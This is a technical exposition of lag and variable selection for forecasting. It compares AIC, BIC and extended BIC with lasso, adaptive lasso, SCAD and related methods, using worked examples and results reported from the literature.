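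Nicholson and Yan timed rolling validation and the online method over a training period of 76 observations. Rolling validation took 1,307 milliseconds on average, against 359 for the online method with gradient descent and 368 with Newton's method. The time saved in practice is smaller than these figures suggest, because the online method still needs one round of rolling validation first. When they skipped that round, the results depended heavily on the starting value.

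They then compared forecasts in 100 simulated series of 250 observations, with twelve lags of the target and of ten exogenous series. They also forecast three US macroeconomic series one quarter ahead, using twelve lags of each series and of 86 others. They chose $\lambda$ on data from 1988 to mid-1997 and tested the forecasts on the 90 quarters from then to the end of 2019. The table shows each method's MSFE relative to a fixed $\lambda$:

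| Method | Simulation | Federal funds rate | Consumer prices | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\lambda$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rolling window | 0.992 | 1.014 | 1.074 | 1.075 |
| Online, gradient descent | 0.981 | 0.884 | 0.968 | 0.939 |
| Online, Newton | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.995 | 0.930 |

(The paper labels the last series industrial production, but its code in the Federal Reserve's database is the one for real GDP.)

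The rolling window did worse than a fixed $\lambda$ on all three real series, although it is meant to adapt. It chooses $\lambda$ from a few dozen squared errors, which a handful of bad quarters can dominate. Nicholson and Yan note that it changed $\lambda$ less often than the online methods but by larger amounts, because it could only move between points on the grid.

The online method beat the fixed $\lambda$ everywhere, by up to 12%. Nicholson and Yan attribute this to changes in the series over time, but that can't explain the 2% gain in the simulations, where the series were stationary. Part of the gain may come from the sample-size effect, since a fixed $\lambda$ becomes too small as data accumulate. The real-data gains come from one test period and three series, with no standard errors, so the 12% for the federal funds rate may not carry over to other data. With all four ways of setting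 $\lambda$, the lasso also forecast much better than least squares models chosen by AIC or BIC, so in these tests using the lasso mattered more than how $\lambda$ was set.

### Setting the penalty from the noise level

The penalty's main job is to keep out features that match the errors by chance. In theory, a good $\lambda$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, $\sigma$, so a forecaster who knew $\sigma$ could set $\lambda$ without trying many values. Sadhukhan, Wilms and colleagues (2025), in *Autotune*, estimate $\sigma$ while the lasso is still being solved:

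1. Start at half the smallest $\lambda$ that empties the model.
2. Run one round of coordinate descent over all the features.
3. Rank the features by the size of their partial residuals. At the lasso solution, this is the same as ranking them by the size of their coefficients.
4. Add them in that order to a least squares regression until one fails a significance test at the 1% level.
5. Use that regression's residual variance to update $\lambda$, and repeat until the regression stops gaining features. Then solve the lasso once at the final $\lambda$.

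The final $\lambda$ is roughly the starting value multiplied by the share of the target's variance that the regression leaves unexplained. That share is calculated from least squares residuals because the lasso's own residuals are too large and would make $\lambda$ too high.

Sadhukhan and colleagues simulated 80 independent observations with 50 to 750 features, of which five affected the outcome. *Autotune* usually predicted better than a cross-validated lasso, especially with noisy data and many features. It was also at least 15 times faster in timing tests, and finding $\lambda$ took 10% to 17% of its running time.

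They also tested it on vector autoregressions with up to 30 series and 100 or 200 observations. It was at least 60 times faster than cross-validation that respects the order of the data, and its coefficients were about as accurate with few series and more accurate with many. But the simulated models had only one lag and the tests didn't measure forecast errors, so they provide little evidence of how well it chooses lags for a forecast. The paper's stock market example doesn't provide much either, because it predicts the Dow Jones index from share prices on the same day.

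Sadhukhan and colleagues report that *Autotune* loses accuracy when the features explain most of the target's variance. This is a concern for a series like the federal funds rate, where each value predicts the next very well. They also haven't proved that the algorithm always converges.

*The Pivotal Information Criterion* (Sardy, van Cutsem and van de Geer, 2026) sets $\lambda$ without using the target. It chooses $\lambda$ large enough to leave the model empty 95% of the time when no feature has any predictive value. For the ordinary lasso, this value depends on the noise level $\sigma$. If the objective uses the square root of the mean squared error instead, $\sigma$ cancels out, and the smallest $\lambda$ that empties the model is the largest correlation between the target and any feature. The forecaster can then generate 2,000 targets of pure noise, find the largest correlation for each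 one, and use the 95th percentile as $\lambda$.

For 132 features and 250 observations, a formula in the paper gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.22, or 3.6 standard errors. This is much stricter than AIC and BIC, whose equivalent thresholds are 1.4 and 2.3 standard errors.

It works well for finding the true features. In one test, Sardy and colleagues simulated 100 observations of 100 uncorrelated features, five of which mattered:

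| Method | True features found | Useless share of selected | Selects something from pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal criterion, lasso penalty | 91% | 1% | 4% |
| Pivotal criterion, SCAD penalty | 96% | 1% | 4% |
| Lasso, 10-fold cross-validation | 100% | 69% | 43% |
| Forward stepwise, BIC | 100% | 46% | 96% |

When neighboring features had a correlation of 0.8, the useless share rose to 25% with the lasso penalty and 11% with SCAD.

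Such a high threshold makes forecasts worse, because the lasso shrinks every large coefficient by 3.6 standard errors. With three large coefficients, uncorrelated features and $T = 250$, this would raise the expected MSFE by about 16%, compared with 1% for least squares on the same three features. A forecaster should therefore re-estimate the coefficients by least squares or use SCAD. Sardy and colleagues re-estimated them in their tests on six real datasets, and the criterion predicted about as well as a cross-validated lasso on most of them, with far fewer features. But they also re-estimated the cross-validated lasso's coefficients, which puts it at a disadvantage because cross-validation chooses a $\lambda$ that suits shrunken coefficients, and least squares removes the shrinkage that made the extra features harmless.

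None of those datasets is a time series, and the noise calibration assumes independent observations. If two unrelated monthly series each have a correlation of 0.9 with their own previous value, chance correlations between them will be about three times as large as they would be with independent observations. A threshold of 0.22 would often let an unrelated series like this into the model, at least until the target's own lags account for the target's persistence. Ahrens and colleagues include a similar noise-based penalty in their software but left it out of the consumption example because they considered the independence assumption too restrictive for time series.

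## When does each method find the right lags and variables?

The "right" lags and variables can mean either the exact set that drives the target or any set that forecasts about as well as possible. A selection method is *consistent* if its chance of picking exactly the true model approaches 1 as the sample grows. It is *efficient* if its forecast error above the unavoidable $\sigma^2$ approaches that of the best candidate. BIC is consistent if the true model is one of the candidates, and AIC is efficient if the true model has infinitely many lags.

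### Why BIC finds a finite true model

A consistent criterion has to keep every useful feature and drop every useless one. With enough data, AIC and BIC both keep the useful ones, because omitting one raises the log of the residual variance by an amount that doesn't shrink as $T$ grows, while the penalty for each feature, $2/T$ for AIC and $\log(T)/T$ for BIC, falls toward zero.

Useless features are harder to keep out. Adding one lowers the log of the residual variance by about $1/T$ on average, which shrinks exactly as fast as AIC's charge. AIC's chance of including the feature therefore never falls, but BIC's does:

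| Observations | 80 | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC includes a given useless feature | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| BIC includes a given useless feature | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The interest rate example has 13 useless features. If they were uncorrelated, a subset search with AIC would include at least one of them about 89% of the time at any sample size. BIC would do so 38% of the time at $T = 80$ and 3% at $T = 10{,}000$.

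This works only if the search includes the true model. In this example, a common-lag search doesn't include it, so BIC ends up choosing the ten-feature model however long the series is.

The errors also affect whether a method finds the right lags. Bardet, Kamila and Kengne (2019), in *Consistent model selection criteria and goodness-of-fit test for affine causal processes*, show that BIC's penalty doesn't always guarantee consistency. Their counterexample is an autoregression whose error variance depends on the whole history of past errors. Daily financial returns have somewhat similar errors, with calm and turbulent stretches.

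### Why AIC forecasts well when no finite model is true

A series may depend on all of its past values, with smaller effects at longer lags. There is then no true finite lag order to find, and the best order for forecasting rises as more data make it possible to estimate more coefficients.

Ritei Shibata proved in 1980 that AIC is efficient in this setting when the model forecasts an independent copy of the series. Ing and Wei proved the same in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes* (2005) for the usual case, in which the model forecasts the same series it was fitted to.

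The extra error from using $m$ lags is roughly the cost of the omitted lags plus $m\sigma^2/T$. Now take a criterion that charges $\alpha/T$ per lag. Each lag lowers the residual variance by about $\sigma^2/T$ through chance alone, which cancels part of the charge, so in large samples the criterion picks the order that minimizes

$$\text{(cost of omitted lags)} + (\alpha - 1)\frac{m\sigma^2}{T}$$

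For AIC, where $\alpha = 2$, this is exactly the extra forecast error from estimating a coefficient. BIC sets $\alpha = \log T$, so at $T = 250$ it treats that error as 4.5 times its actual size.

For example, suppose that omitting all lags beyond $m$ adds $\sigma^2/m^2$ to the forecast error. The table shows the order that minimizes each criterion's version of the sum and the resulting extra error as a share of $\sigma^2$.

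| | AIC: lags | AIC: extra error | BIC: lags | BIC: extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 250$ | 8 | 4.8% | 5 | 6.0% |
| $T = 10{,}000$ | 27 | 0.41% | 13 | 0.72% |

BIC's extra error is 26% larger than AIC's in the smaller sample and 77% larger in the bigger one, so by the standard of efficiency, BIC gets worse relative to AIC with more data. But the total MSFE, which includes the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, differs by only 1.2% and 0.3%, so the difference in extra error may be too small for a forecaster to care about.

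AIC's advantage also depends on how fast the effects fade. Ing and Wei show that if the effects shrink exponentially, as in any autoregression whose errors also carry over from one period to the next (an ARMA model), every fixed penalty above $1/T$ is efficient. If they fade more slowly, as in the table, AIC does strictly better than the others.

Ing and Wei simulated ARMA series of 60 to 1,000 observations and compared AIC with the single lag order that forecast best on average. In most settings, AIC's extra error was 1.2 to 1.8 times that of the best single order. For one process that was nearly pure noise, the ratio was 3.5 in short series and 2.0 at 1,000 observations. Compared with picking the best order for each individual series, which requires knowing the true process, AIC's extra error was about 6 times as large with 60 observations and 14 to 16 times as large with 1,000.

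These results assume that the list of candidate models grows with the data. Many forecasters instead have a fixed list with no true model on it. Hsu, Ing and Tong, in *On Model Selection from a Finite Family of Possibly Misspecified Time Series*, point out that neither AIC nor BIC is efficient in that case. If two candidates would forecast equally well with ideal coefficients, the one with less estimation error is better, but AIC sometimes picks the one with more.

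BIC has a different problem with a fixed list. It measures estimation error by counting coefficients, which can mislead when every model is wrong. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* constructs pairs of regressions in which the larger model forecasts better but BIC almost surely selects the smaller one in large samples. In one pair, the model with one predictor overfits more than the model with two. Hsu and colleagues propose a criterion that estimates the two sources of error separately and apply it to AR-X models.

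### Why no criterion can do both

AIC is minimax-rate optimal, meaning that its worst-case error, over all the coefficients the true model might have, shrinks as fast as any method's can. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent criterion can also have this property.

Suppose one lag is doubtful. If its true coefficient is zero, a consistent method almost always drops it when $T$ is large. If the coefficient is instead $c$ standard errors from zero, the data look much the same, so the method usually still drops the lag. Dropping it adds $c^2\sigma^2/T$ to the MSFE and keeping it adds $\sigma^2/T$, so dropping it is worse when $c > 1$. A consistent method's threshold, measured in standard errors, must rise with $T$, so the largest $c$ at which it usually drops the lag rises too.

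The table gives the expected extra error from one uncorrelated lag, in units of $\sigma^2/T$, when the forecaster keeps the lag only if its estimated coefficient passes the threshold.

| | Useless lag | Worst possible coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the lag | 1 | 1 |
| AIC, any $T$ | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| BIC, $T = 250$ | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| BIC, $T = 10{,}000$ | 0.03 | 5.2 |
| BIC, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.003 | 7.7 |

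As the sample grows, BIC almost always drops useless lags, but its worst-case forecast loss grows without limit relative to the loss from keeping every lag. At $T = 250$, if the lag and the errors both have variance 1, the most damaging coefficient is about 0.15, and BIC drops that lag about half the time. One such lag adds 1.3% of $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared forecast error, and ten would add 13%.

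BIC doesn't always forecast better than AIC, even when the true model is finite. In a separate study of a regression with one slope that might be zero, Yang calls the usual advice, to use BIC for finite true models and AIC for infinite ones, "far from being accurate". The conventional 5% significance test was also a poor way to decide whether to estimate the slope in that study.

Some procedures help the forecaster judge whether the true model is finite or infinite. One that Hsu and colleagues describe runs BIC on part of the data and then on all of it. If BIC selects the same model both times, the true model is probably finite and the forecaster keeps BIC's choice. If the two models differ, the forecaster uses AIC. Liu and Yang's *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) gives an index for the same purpose. These procedures are consistent for a finite true model and efficient for an infinite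 one. This is compatible with Yang's theorem because both guarantees hold for one fixed process as the data accumulate. At any given sample size, the procedures still do badly for some coefficients a few standard errors from zero.

### The lasso's condition for finding the true model

More data may not be enough for the lasso to find the right lags and variables, because correlations between features can make it select a useless one at almost every penalty. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) gives the condition under which this doesn't happen, called the irrepresentable condition.

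Suppose the lasso has selected exactly the true features. Shrinkage leaves part of the target unexplained, so each selected feature still has a covariance of exactly $\lambda$ with the residual, with the same sign as its coefficient. A useless feature stays out only if its own covariance with the residual is smaller than $\lambda$ in size. To check this, regress the useless feature on the true ones, multiply each resulting coefficient by the sign of that true feature's effect on the target, and add them up. The total must be between −1 and 1. In matrix form, with $C_{11}$ for the correlations among the true features, $C_{21}$ for those between useless and true features, and $\beta_1$ for the true coefficients,

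$$\left|\,C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(\beta_1)\right| < 1$$

for every useless feature. Zhao and Yu prove that this is sufficient and almost necessary, for independent errors.

Lags of a series often satisfy the condition. If the correlation between neighboring lags is $\rho$ and it falls to $\rho^2$ two periods apart, $\rho^3$ three apart and so on, the condition always holds. But many economic series have cycles, and their correlations fall differently. Take a series that follows $x_t = 1.33x_{t-1} - 0.67x_{t-2}$ plus noise, which has an irregular cycle of about ten periods. The correlations between its lags are:

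| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Lag 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Lag 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Let the target depend on lags 1 and 3, each with a coefficient of 0.5, and not on lag 2. Regressing lag 2 on the other two lags gives a coefficient of $0.8/1.4 = 0.57$ on each. Their sum is 1.14, so the condition fails. Even with unlimited data, the lasso path is:

| $\lambda$ | Lag 1 | Lag 2 (useless) | Lag 3 |
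|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The lasso selects lag 2 first, because its covariance with the target is 0.8 and those of the true lags, 1 and 3, are only 0.7. It keeps lag 2 until $\lambda$ reaches zero. BIC with a subset search would select the true lags once $T$ was large. If the effects of lags 1 and 3 had opposite signs, the two coefficients of 0.57 from regressing lag 2 on them would cancel, and the lasso could find the true model too.

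A model with the wrong lags or variables can still forecast well. At $\lambda = 0.10$, the lasso's coefficients add only 0.017 to the expected squared error, an increase of less than 2% if the error variance is 1.

Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices to see how often the condition holds when all the true coefficients are positive. With 16 candidate features, it held 94% of the time if two of them mattered and 45% if four did. With 128 candidates, it held 43% of the time if 16 mattered and less than 1% if 32 did. Random matrices aren't a good model of lags, but given these results it's hard to assume that the condition holds in a large AR-X model.

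To keep useless features out, the lasso also needs a $\lambda$ that shrinks toward zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt{T}$, on the scale of the table. The $\lambda$ that forecasts best usually shrinks at about the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate, so a lasso tuned by rolling validation tends to keep some useless features even where the irrepresentable condition holds. The choice between AIC and BIC involves the same conflict between forecasting well and selecting the right features, with the penalty per coefficient in place of $\lambda$.

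### How the adaptive lasso relaxes the condition

Zhao and Yu attribute the failure to shrinkage. The lasso shrinks the true coefficients too much, so it adds a correlated but irrelevant variable to compensate. The adaptive lasso's weights counter this.

In the example above, suppose least squares estimates the three coefficients as 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. If each lag's weight is one over its estimate, lags 1 and 3 have weights of 2.2 and lag 2 has a weight of 10. Lag 2 now stays out because $0.57 \times 2.2 + 0.57 \times 2.2 = 2.5$ is less than 10. As $T$ grows, the estimate for a useless lag goes to zero and its weight goes to infinity, so this inequality eventually holds whatever the correlations are.

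Medeiros and Mendes proved in 2016 that, in large samples, the adaptive lasso selects the right predictors in time series regressions and estimates their coefficients as well as if the forecaster had known those predictors in advance. The result also covers regressions whose errors are not normal and have a variance that changes over time. Bardet and colleagues cite a similar result for autoregressions of a single series, both stationary and nonstationary.

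Yang's tradeoff still applies, because a method that finds the true model this reliably must sometimes drop coefficients of moderate size. The weights are also noisy in short samples. With $T = 250$ and an error variance of 1, the least squares estimate for lag 2 has a standard error of about 0.22, so estimates of 0.3 or more are not rare, and these are large enough for the method to select lag 2 again.

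### Persistent predictors

Two unrelated series can have a large correlation in a sample if both move slowly. When each one drifts above or below its average for long stretches, a few overlapping stretches are enough to make them look related. Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024), in *ARMAr-LASSO*, state the size of the effect for independent series in which each value depends on the last one with coefficients $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$. The sample correlation has a standard deviation of about

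$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\phi_i\phi_j}{1-\phi_i\phi_j}}$$

They use this formula for pairs of predictors, but it applies equally to a useless predictor and an unrelated target. Chance correlations hurt the lasso in both cases, because those between predictors can break the irrepresentable condition in the sample, and those with the target push useless features over the threshold.

Including the target's own lags reduces the problem, but the lasso shrinks their coefficients too. This leaves some of the target's persistence unexplained, and the lasso may select unrelated predictors to fit it.

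Tonini and colleagues' remedy, the ARMAr-LASSO, has two steps:

1. Fit a separate ARMA model to each predictor and keep only its residuals, the part of each value that the predictor's own past didn't forecast.
2. Run the lasso on these residuals together with lags of the target.

The residuals have little persistence, so they produce fewer chance correlations. The lags of the target replace the predictable part of the predictors that the filter removed. This replacement is exact if the predictors and the errors all have the same $\phi$, because the removed part then equals $\phi$ times the target's last value, apart from new noise.

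In one experiment, Tonini and colleagues simulated 150 observations of 75 predictors, ten of which mattered. The table combines their results with the chance correlations that the formula implies. The last column gives the new method's root MSFE relative to the lasso's.

| $\phi$ | Typical chance correlation | Useless predictors selected: lasso | Useless predictors selected: ARMAr-LASSO | Relative root MSFE |
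|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 7.1% | 3.2% | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 30.2% | 3.3% | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 31.6% | 3.1% | 0.69 |

This experiment favored the new method because all the series had the same $\phi$ and the lasso had no lags of the target. A second experiment, with 75 to 300 predictors, was fairer because the predictors had different dynamics and it included a lasso with two lags of the target and of every predictor, much like an AR-X model. That lasso's root MSFE was 0.78 to 1.00 times the plain lasso's, and the ARMAr-LASSO's was 0.67 to 0.80 times, so most of the gain remained.

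Tonini and colleagues also forecast euro area inflation 12 and 24 months ahead, using 309 monthly series from 1997 to 2018 and rolling ten-year windows. The ARMAr-LASSO's root MSFE was 32% lower than the lasso's at 12 months and 11% lower at 24 months. It was 5% and 11% lower than that of an autoregression with its lag order chosen by BIC, but only the 24-month difference was statistically significant. The ordinary lasso's root MSFE was 39% and 8% higher than the autoregression's.

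Persistence may not be the only reason. The study used BIC to choose the lasso's penalty $\lambda$, and BIC can choose far too small a value when there are more candidates than observations, as there were here. At 12 months, with windows of 120 observations, the lasso selected 66 variables on average, while the ARMAr-LASSO selected six.

### Trending predictors that move together

Some series, such as short-term and long-term interest rates, wander without returning to any fixed level but stay close to each other. Econometricians call such series cointegrated if some combination of them, such as the gap between the two rates, is stationary. The gap may help forecast a target even if neither rate does alone.

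The lasso tends to miss the gap between two rates. Suppose the target moves one for one with the gap, which has a variance of 1, so the true coefficients on the two rates are 1 and −1. If one rate is a random walk with steps of variance 1, both rates have a standard deviation of about 7 in a sample of 300. The lasso standardizes each series, so its penalty applies to coefficients of 7 and −7. If it keeps the two coefficients equal and opposite, it shrinks their size from 1 to $1 - 14\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.05$, less than one standard error, they are 0.30 and −0.30, while the coefficient on a single stationary feature with the same predictive value would be 0.95. At $\lambda = 0.08$, which corresponds to AIC's threshold, the lasso drops both rates. A longer sample doesn't help, because the standard deviation of a random walk grows as fast as the standard errors shrink.

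AIC and BIC don't have this problem if the search considers both rates together, because their penalty for including a coefficient doesn't depend on its size.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Cointegrated Regressors*, prove that the lasso's estimates don't converge to the true coefficients in this situation. They recommend SCAD or the minimax concave penalty (MCP), both of which level off for large coefficients. They also propose capping the total penalty, which lets them prove that the best solution has the right features in large samples.

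Chen and colleagues simulated 300 observations of 300 predictors, some stationary, some nonstationary but not cointegrated, and some cointegrated. For each method, they computed the ratio of its average MSFE to that of least squares on the true features, at every $\lambda$ on a grid. The lowest ratio for SCAD and MCP was close to 1. The lasso's ratio never fell below 1.7, so no method of tuning $\lambda$ could have made it competitive.

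They then forecast the euro area unemployment rate one, two and three months ahead, using data from January 2000 to September 2025. The smaller set of predictors had the rate's own last value and 37 other euro area indicators, and the larger set added series for individual countries. They used rolling windows of 120 to 240 months and three overlapping test periods, which made 18 comparisons. The benchmark in each comparison was the best of three simple forecasts: no change, a continuing trend, and an autoregression with its lag order chosen by BIC.

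The table shows some of the root MSFEs, in percentage points of unemployment, for the 38 predictors and the test period 2020 to 2025.

| Window | Months ahead | Best benchmark | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 months | 2 | 0.207 | 0.209 | 0.164 | 0.178 |
| 120 months | 3 | 0.284 | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.274 |
| 240 months | 2 | 0.209 | 0.197 | 0.162 | 0.164 |
| 240 months | 3 | 0.287 | 0.265 | 0.241 | 0.238 |

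With 38 predictors, SCAD and MCP beat the best benchmark in all 18 comparisons, and the lasso beat it in eight. The best benchmark was picked in hindsight from three, including the BIC-selected autoregression, so SCAD and MCP also beat that autoregression every time. Where the lasso lost, it may have lost to one of the other two benchmarks. The lasso selected about two of the 37 other indicators on average, nearly always business or consumer confidence, while SCAD and MCP selected about eight, spread across finance, industry, prices and confidence. The 18 comparisons share much of the same data, including the pandemic, so they are weaker evidence than 18 independent tests.

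Differencing every series would remove the trends, but it would also discard the gap between the series. A forecaster who already knows which series move together can keep the gap by including it as a predictor.

### Unit roots and structural breaks

A series has a unit root if shocks to it never fade, as in a random walk. Unit roots do little harm when AIC or BIC chooses the lag order of an autoregression. You can rewrite any autoregression with $p$ lags as one lag of the level plus $p - 1$ lags of the change in the series. Adding another lag adds one more change, which is stationary, so AIC and BIC keep a useless lag about as often as they do for a stationary series. Tsay proved in 1984 that BIC stays consistent in this case.

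Exogenous series with unit roots are riskier. If a random walk is regressed on an unrelated random walk without the target's own lags, the R-squared doesn't fall toward zero as $T$ grows, and both AIC and BIC will nearly always include the useless series. An AR-X search mostly avoids this problem because models that contain the target's own lag 1 fit far better.

A structural break, a sudden lasting change in how a series behaves, distorts lag selection more. Take a series of independent values with variance 1 whose mean jumps by 2 halfway through the sample. Its true lag order is zero. But values from the same half share a mean, so the correlation between neighboring values is about 0.5 over the whole sample, and it is nearly as high between values several periods apart. A model with $m$ lags has a residual variance of about $1 + 1/(m+1)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows. At $T = 250$,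 BIC selects about five lags and AIC about ten. At $T = 5{,}000$, BIC selects more than 20.

The extra lags help the model track the series' current level, but detecting the jump and averaging the observations since then gives better forecasts. The average has an expected MSFE of 1.01, compared with about 1.19 for the five-lag model. The same correlations would also lead the lasso to include many lags.

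### What a selected predictor means

A predictor can enter a model because it improves the forecast, even if it has no effect on the target. In the example with the cyclical series, the lasso selects lag 2 first although the target doesn't depend on it. The same thing can happen without any statistical error. Yields on two-year government bonds tend to rise before the Federal Reserve raises its rate, because bond traders expect the increase. They belong in a model that forecasts the federal funds rate, but pushing yields up wouldn't make the Federal Reserve raise its rate. Econometricians say that one series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves the forecast, whether or not it affects the other series.

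A variable that a method leaves out may still cause the outcome. If a central bank adjusted interest rates to offset every expected change in inflation, inflation would stay near its target and interest rates would appear useless for forecasting it.

The selected set can also change a lot between samples without much effect on the forecasts. Suppose the target depends on one series with a coefficient of 0.3, a second series has a correlation of 0.95 with the first, and all variances are 1. The second series fits better by chance about a third of the time at $T = 80$ and still about 7% of the time at $T = 1{,}000$. Using it in place of the first raises the expected squared error by less than 1%. With dozens of such near ties among the lags of related series, a few more months of data can change the selected set considerably.

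In the inflation forecasts by Tonini and colleagues, the lasso mostly selected industry surveys, interest rates and unemployment, while the ARMAr-LASSO selected almost only price series. Its choices were fairly steady from window to window, except in a few forecasts made between late 2008 and early 2010, during the financial crisis, when it selected many more predictors from several groups.

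## What happens when predictors outnumber observations?

A model with twelve lags of the target and of each of twenty exogenous series has 252 candidate features, but twenty years of monthly data provide only 240 observations. Candidate features quickly outnumber observations when forecasters draw on a large database. In the US macroeconomic forecasts by Nicholson and Yan, each target has 88 other series as possible predictors, so twelve lags of every series give $N = 1{,}068$ candidate features for 239 quarters of data.

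### Why least squares has no unique answer

A tiny case shows the problem. Suppose there are two quarters of data and three features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Quarter 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Coefficients of 2, 3 and 0 fit both quarters exactly. So do 0, 1 and 2, and so does $(2-a,\ 3-a,\ a)$ for any number $a$. If the three features are 1, 1 and 0 next quarter, the first set of coefficients forecasts 5 and the second forecasts 1. Other values of $a$ can produce any other forecast. The data give no reason to prefer one of these forecasts over another.

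When the number of predictors $N$ exceeds the number of observations $T$, least squares has no unique solution. Some weighted sum of the columns of $X$, with weights not all zero, is zero in every row, so adding any multiple of those weights to the coefficients leaves the fit unchanged. In matrix form, least squares solves $X^\top X\beta = X^\top y$. The matrix $X^\top X$ is $N \times N$ but has rank at most $T$, so it has no inverse.

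### How AIC and BIC break down

A model with $T$ linearly independent columns fits the sample perfectly, so its residual variance is zero and the log of that variance is minus infinity. The penalty is finite, 2 for AIC and $\log T$ for BIC, so both criteria rank this model above every model that doesn't fit perfectly.

The trouble starts before the fit is perfect. With $m$ useless features fixed in advance, the expected residual variance is $\sigma^2(1 - m/T)$. Putting this into the formula for AIC, the full model's score minus the empty model's is about

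$$\log\left(1 - \frac{m}{T}\right) + \frac{2m}{T}$$

For BIC, $\log T$ replaces the 2. The table gives the differences for $T = 100$, where a negative number means the criterion selects the useless features over no features. The last column gives the expected MSFE, which is $\sigma^2\big(1 + m/(T-m-1)\big)$ if the features are independent and normal.

| Useless features | AIC | BIC | AICc | Expected MSFE |
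|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +0.21 | +0.86 | +0.42 | $1.3\sigma^2$ |
| 50 | +0.31 | +1.61 | +1.48 | $2.0\sigma^2$ |
| 75 | +0.11 | +2.07 | +5.57 | $4.1\sigma^2$ |
| 80 | −0.01 | +2.08 | +8.00 | $5.2\sigma^2$ |
| 90 | −0.50 | +1.84 | +23.9 | $11\sigma^2$ |
| 99 | −2.63 | −0.05 | undefined | infinite |

AIC rises until the model has half as many features as observations, then falls, and drops below the empty model's score at $m/T \approx 0.8$. At that point the model it prefers has about five times the MSFE of a forecast that uses no features. BIC holds out until $m/T$ is about 0.99. (Both crossings come slightly earlier in practice, because the residual variance fluctuates and the average of its log is below the log of its average.)

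AICc's larger penalty prevents this, but its formula divides by $T - m - 3$, which is zero at $m = T - 3$ and negative for larger $m$. A program that applies the formula without checking the denominator's sign would give those larger models excellent scores.

The usual remedy is to cap the number of lags searched. Nicholson and Yan restrict the maximum lags so that $ks + p < T$. With 88 exogenous series and 239 quarters, using the same two lags for every series takes 176 features and using three takes 264, so the search can include at most two. Their test period starts in the third quarter of 1997, when only 149 quarters were available, and the cap then allows just one. The search therefore can't include the same quarter of the previous year for any exogenous series, however useful that lag is.

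The cap $m < T$ also doesn't stop AIC from selecting too many features. A model with two shared lags and twelve own lags has 188 features. Dropping the first twelve quarters leaves 227 rows, so $m/T$ is 0.83, and AIC would select this model over an empty one even if every feature were useless. Nicholson and colleagues recommend least squares only when there are substantially fewer predictors than observations, a much stronger requirement than $m < T$.

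### Searching all subsets brings the trouble forward

If $N$ is at least $T$ and the search covers all subsets, AIC and BIC have no useful minimum. Any $T$ of the columns typically fit the data perfectly, so both criteria equal minus infinity for all these models. Limiting the search to, say, ten features removes the tie, but the winner's curse remains.

In the monthly example, with $N = 132$ and $T = 250$, suppose that every feature is useless and uncorrelated with the others. Each feature's t-statistic is then roughly a standard normal draw. The largest of $N$ such draws in absolute value grows like $\sqrt{2\log N}$, which is 3.1 for $N = 132$, though its median is about 2.8. BIC's cut-off at this sample size is 2.35, so it would reject any one useless feature 98% of the time but keep at least one of the 132 about 92% of the time.

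The problem gets worse as features enter the model, because each one that fits the noise lowers the estimated error variance. That raises the t-statistics of the features still outside the model, so more of them pass the entry threshold.

### The extended BIC

The derivation of BIC in an earlier section gave every model the same prior probability. This puts most of the prior probability on large models, because there are far more of them than small ones. With 132 candidates, there are about 375,000 models with three features and $3 \times 10^{14}$ with ten. Under this prior, before seeing any data, the true model is about 800 million times more likely to have ten features than three.

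Chen and Chen proposed a fix in 2008, the extended BIC. Foygel and Drton (2011), in *Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models*, give the reasoning. Let the prior probability of a model with $m$ features be proportional to

$$\binom{N}{m}^{-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ every model is equally likely, as in BIC. At $\gamma = 1$ every model *size* is equally likely, and the models of each size share that probability equally.

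Under Bayes' rule, the log of the prior is added to the log of the average likelihood. BIC is $-2/T$ times the latter, so the new prior adds $\frac{2\gamma}{T}\log\binom{N}{m}$ to the score. When $m$ is small compared with $N$, the number of models of size $m$ is roughly $N^m$ divided by a much smaller number, and its log is roughly $m\log N$. This gives

$$\text{EBIC} = \log\hat\sigma^2 + \frac{m\,(\log T + 2\gamma\log N)}{T}$$

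The penalty per feature now depends on how many candidates the search covers. *Robust Information Criterion for Model Selection in Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models* (2022) keeps the exact binomial term. For 10 features chosen from 132 candidates, that term is $\log\binom{132}{10} = 33$. The simpler formula is stricter because it uses $10\log 132 = 49$ instead.

The table compares the criteria when all candidate predictors are useless and uncorrelated with each other, and the error variance is known. Each cut-off is the smallest t-statistic that gets a predictor into the model.

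| | Cut-off, $N=132$, $T=250$ | Useless features kept | Cut-off, $N=1{,}068$, $T=239$ | Useless features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.41 | 21 | 1.41 | 168 |
| BIC | 2.35 | 2.5 | 2.34 | 21 |
| EBIC, $\gamma=0.5$ | 3.23 | 0.2 | 3.53 | 0.4 |
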